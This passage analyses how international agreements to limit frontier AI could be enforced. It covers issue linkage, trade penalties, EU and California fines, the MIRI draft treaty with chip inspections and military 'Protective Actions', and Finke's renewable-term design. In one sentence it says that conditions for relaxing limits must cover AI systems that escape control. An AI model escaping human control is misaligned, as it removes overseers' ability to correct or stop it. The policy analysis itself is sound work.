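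Chips and safety rules probably interact in the opposite way. A state that hides chips from inspectors gains more if it can also use them for a forbidden training run, and the run is easier to conceal on hidden chips. If a state gained 22 instead of 14 by cheating on both, even the stronger package would fail. Tariffs on farm goods or clothing would support an AI safety rule better.

Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, also finds that the effect depends on how the subjects interact. Linkage increases deterrence when a government could bear losing either agreement but not both. When the subjects interact in the opposite way, linkage reduces deterrence, and governments may do better to assign each subject to a separate national agency.

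All these models assume that a cheat will still care about cooperation after the others respond. A government that expected a secret AI project to give it a lasting military advantage might not. If *d* falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the loss from ending the stronger package falls from 21 to 9, which is less than the gain of 14 from cheating. The models also assume that the others will carry out their threat to end trade, even though doing so hurts them too. After a breach, every member may be tempted to forgive the cheat and resume trading, and a member that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

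### Penalties for staying outside

Members can also penalise countries that never joined. Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members and later stopped exporting to them. They extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member was exempt from these restrictions if it showed that it met the protocol's limits.

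Countries that stayed out lost more trade as membership grew, because each new member also refused to trade in these goods with outsiders. It is hard to say how many governments joined for this reason, since the protocol also offered money and extra time. The restrictions also raised questions under trade law. Limão quotes the European Commission's concern about environmental trade measures against World Trade Organization members that had not signed the environmental agreement in question.

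William Nordhaus (2015) tested a more general penalty in *Climate Clubs*. In his model, 15 regions decide whether to join a club whose members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions. Members put the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders, however much pollution its production caused. Nordhaus tried tariffs of up to 10% and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton.

In Nordhaus's model, no club with serious emission cuts was stable without a tariff on non-members, because each region did better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. Small tariffs also benefited the members that imposed them, which made the threat more believable. A real club would risk retaliation, so Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to permit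 the tariffs and forbid retaliation against them.

A club of this kind can therefore support a light obligation more easily than a burdensome one. For AI, a government might require incident reports to avoid a modest penalty, but it would take a much larger penalty to get it to halt frontier training.

Conconi and Perroni set aside cheating and ask when a country would refuse to join at all. Making trade cooperation conditional on environmental cooperation is most likely to help when trade matters much more than the environmental rule and outsiders would otherwise benefit from the members' efforts. But if the environmental rule is expensive and outsiders gain little from others' efforts, the condition can drive a country out of both agreements. An AI club that demanded a halt might lose members that would have accepted trade and a testing rule separately.

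An AI coalition could penalise outsiders by withholding chips, if its members controlled them, or by refusing to buy AI services from developers that do not follow its rules. Suppose following the rules would cost a developer 10. It would comply if it earned 15 from customers in the coalition's countries, but would give up those customers if it earned only 5 from them. The coalition's own businesses would also lose if the excluded models were better than the alternatives. Members of the Montreal Protocol had less of this problem once companies had developed substitutes for the banned chemicals.

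The EU comes closest to having such a penalty, through its AI Act. But sales conditions cannot apply to systems that a government or company keeps for its own use, which could include some of the most dangerous ones.

### Penalties that already exist

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaching the AI Act, withholding information or refusing to let officials evaluate a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not seem to have announced a fine by early December 2026, but that is little evidence of whether it will. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission fined Apple 13 months after opening a case against it.

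The maximum fine is large but does not guarantee compliance. A developer with an annual turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to 3%, or €900 million. If it gained €500 million by skipping a risk assessment, the fine would deter it only if the chance of paying the maximum were above about 56%. The Commission's stronger power is to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If EU sales of that model made up a quarter of this developer's turnover, a withdrawal would put €7.5 billion a year at risk.

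California's frontier AI law makes a developer's published safety promises binding, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large company. If an early release is worth $10 million, a single fine will not deter the company even if it is certain to be fined, though the state could treat the conduct as several violations. The law also lets the company weaken its promises if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. After that, it only has to follow the weaker version.

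Governments could also stop buying from a developer that broke its commitments. But the clearest such threat in 2026 discourages caution, because the US memorandum of June targets companies that repeatedly limit how agencies use their products. An agency could instead require testing and incident reporting in its contracts, and end a contract after a breach without waiting for a new law.

Export controls can take effect faster than a fine, as the US controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. To use them to enforce an international rule, governments would need to agree in advance on which conduct leads to a loss of access and how a customer regains it.

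### A draft treaty with inspectors and the threat of force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that argues superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty. They offer it as an example to help prepare for negotiations, and describe how governments might build up to it in stages.

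The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes a model to be among the most capable. Several existing models already exceed the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. An executive council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, oversees the technical body that runs the system.

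Inspectors would find cheating mainly by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the banned level of training. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the declared chips are doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

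Larger hidden facilities would be easier to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The draft therefore adds asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods could make the limit on calculations useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need less than 10²² in just over four years, so a developer could train it without approval. The draft bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient but allows work on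 specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

When a member suspects a breach, the accused government has five days to explain itself. The council can then order closer monitoring, demand that the member give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They may also take these actions against countries outside the treaty. Members agree not to retaliate if such an action meets the treaty's conditions.

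The weakest point in the draft is enforcement against its two leading members. The council must approve inspections of suspected sites by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. Each would still have its own intelligence services, full access to the technical body's data and the right to act alone. But a threat by one nuclear power to bomb another's data centre is dangerous to carry out and hard to believe.

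Its legal basis is uncertain too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent, and a country that has not signed the treaty has not consented to military enforcement under it.

By joining, reluctant states would get access to AI chips for permitted uses, protection from other countries' dangerous projects and a way to avoid sanctions. Normally, only members would be able to buy chips. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. They may be right about states that buy chips from either country, but their argument depends on both governments becoming much more worried about AI than they were in 2026.

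### An agreement that ends unless members renew it

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, begins with a similar limit on training but asks when the limit should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, that some less capable AI powers have not, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Other states might respond to a breach with sanctions or take it to the UN Security Council, but Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

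*V* in the compliance condition is therefore mostly the value of being trusted in later dealings. Finke notes that reputation is worth more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and that nobody knows whether they will. If they don't, a state with a decisive lead in AI would have little reason to protect its reputation.

Finke reviewed several treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specifies what would fulfill its purpose. Most explain only how an unhappy member can leave. For AI, he would like conditions that measure whether the danger has fallen, are easy to verify, leave governments free to change their minds and have worked in earlier treaties. No option he considered does well on all four. For example, a fixed date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then. A year without AI incidents is also a poor guide,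 because dangerous models might follow once the limit is lifted, even if those built under it were safe.

He recommends a first term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

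Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a large data centre can be built. The fastest took about four months, so if a country outside the agreement started building one that would match the members' limit, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. He would omit the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
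| Verification | Chip registers, inspectors at declared sites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Left to other proposals; a new organisation judges when the limit can be relaxed |
| Response to a breach | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or attack | Mainly loss of reputation; perhaps sanctions |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice; the member gives up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Four months' notice; no surrender of chips |
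| Offer to reluctant states | Chips for permitted uses and greater security | Freedom to leave |

Disagreement has opposite effects under the two designs. In the draft treaty, the limit stays in force unless the United States and China agree to relax it, so the more worried of the two can keep it in place. In Finke's design, the limit ends unless members agree to continue, so a sceptical government can wait for it to expire. Finke suggests that members could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. This would reduce a sceptical government's power to let the limit expire, but it might make the excluded governments less willing to join.

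### Whether easy exit helps

A government that doubts the danger may sign an agreement if it can leave later. Suppose it is considering a five-year agreement. It sees a 60% chance of gaining 5 a year and a 40% chance of losing 10 a year, and it will learn which after one year. If it must stay for all five years, it expects 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5, and refuses to join. If it can leave after the first year, it expects 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 10 = 11, and joins.

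A notice period reduces that benefit only slightly. The state expects 9.7 with four months' notice and 7 with twelve, so it joins in either case. But if it must also give up chips worth 40 when it leaves, it loses more by leaving than by staying. The exit clause is then worthless to it, so it refuses to join, as it would without one.

A long notice period for withdrawal seems better than a short one, because it gives the other members much more warning and adds little burden for a state that is unsure about joining. A requirement that departing members surrender their chips is harder to judge. It could keep the unsure state out, but without it, a state could import chips as a member, withdraw, and use them to train a dangerous model. Members might compromise by recovering only the chips they had supplied under the agreement.

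Easy exit also weakens the promises of the members that stay, because a state that thinks its partner is likely to leave soon has less to lose by cheating now. In the earlier example, the linked package held because each state expected cooperation to continue indefinitely. If cooperation instead has a chance *p* of surviving each year, *d* in the condition becomes *p* × *d*, and the package holds only if *p* is at least 87%.

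A fixed end date causes a worse version of the same problem. In the last year, members have no future cooperation to lose, so they cheat if they can gain by it. If they expect this, they have less reason to comply the year before, and so on back to the start. The prospect of renewal helps, but Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to expire could spend its final months preparing for larger training runs. A notice period has a similar weakness, which Scher and colleagues partly address by having inspectors supervise the removal of a departing member's chips during the 12 months.

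Past treaties only weakly support the fear that members will leave whenever they can. No country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol or the Biological Weapons Convention, although both allow it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended and withdrew again in 2003. Many governments do not accept the second withdrawal as valid.

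Governments can also stay in a treaty and ignore it. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention banning such weapons, as President Boris Yeltsin later admitted. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals without formally withdrawing. Members of the Paris climate agreement were supposed to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, and Finke reports that only 57 of the 194 had done so by that September.

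An exit clause is worth including even in a strict agreement, because a member that gives notice tells the others it is leaving. If a member cheats instead, the others may keep relying on a rule that no longer works. The other members still need enough time to respond, and four months may be too short. Under Finke's terms, a departing state could build its data centre during the notice period and begin training on the day its obligations ended.
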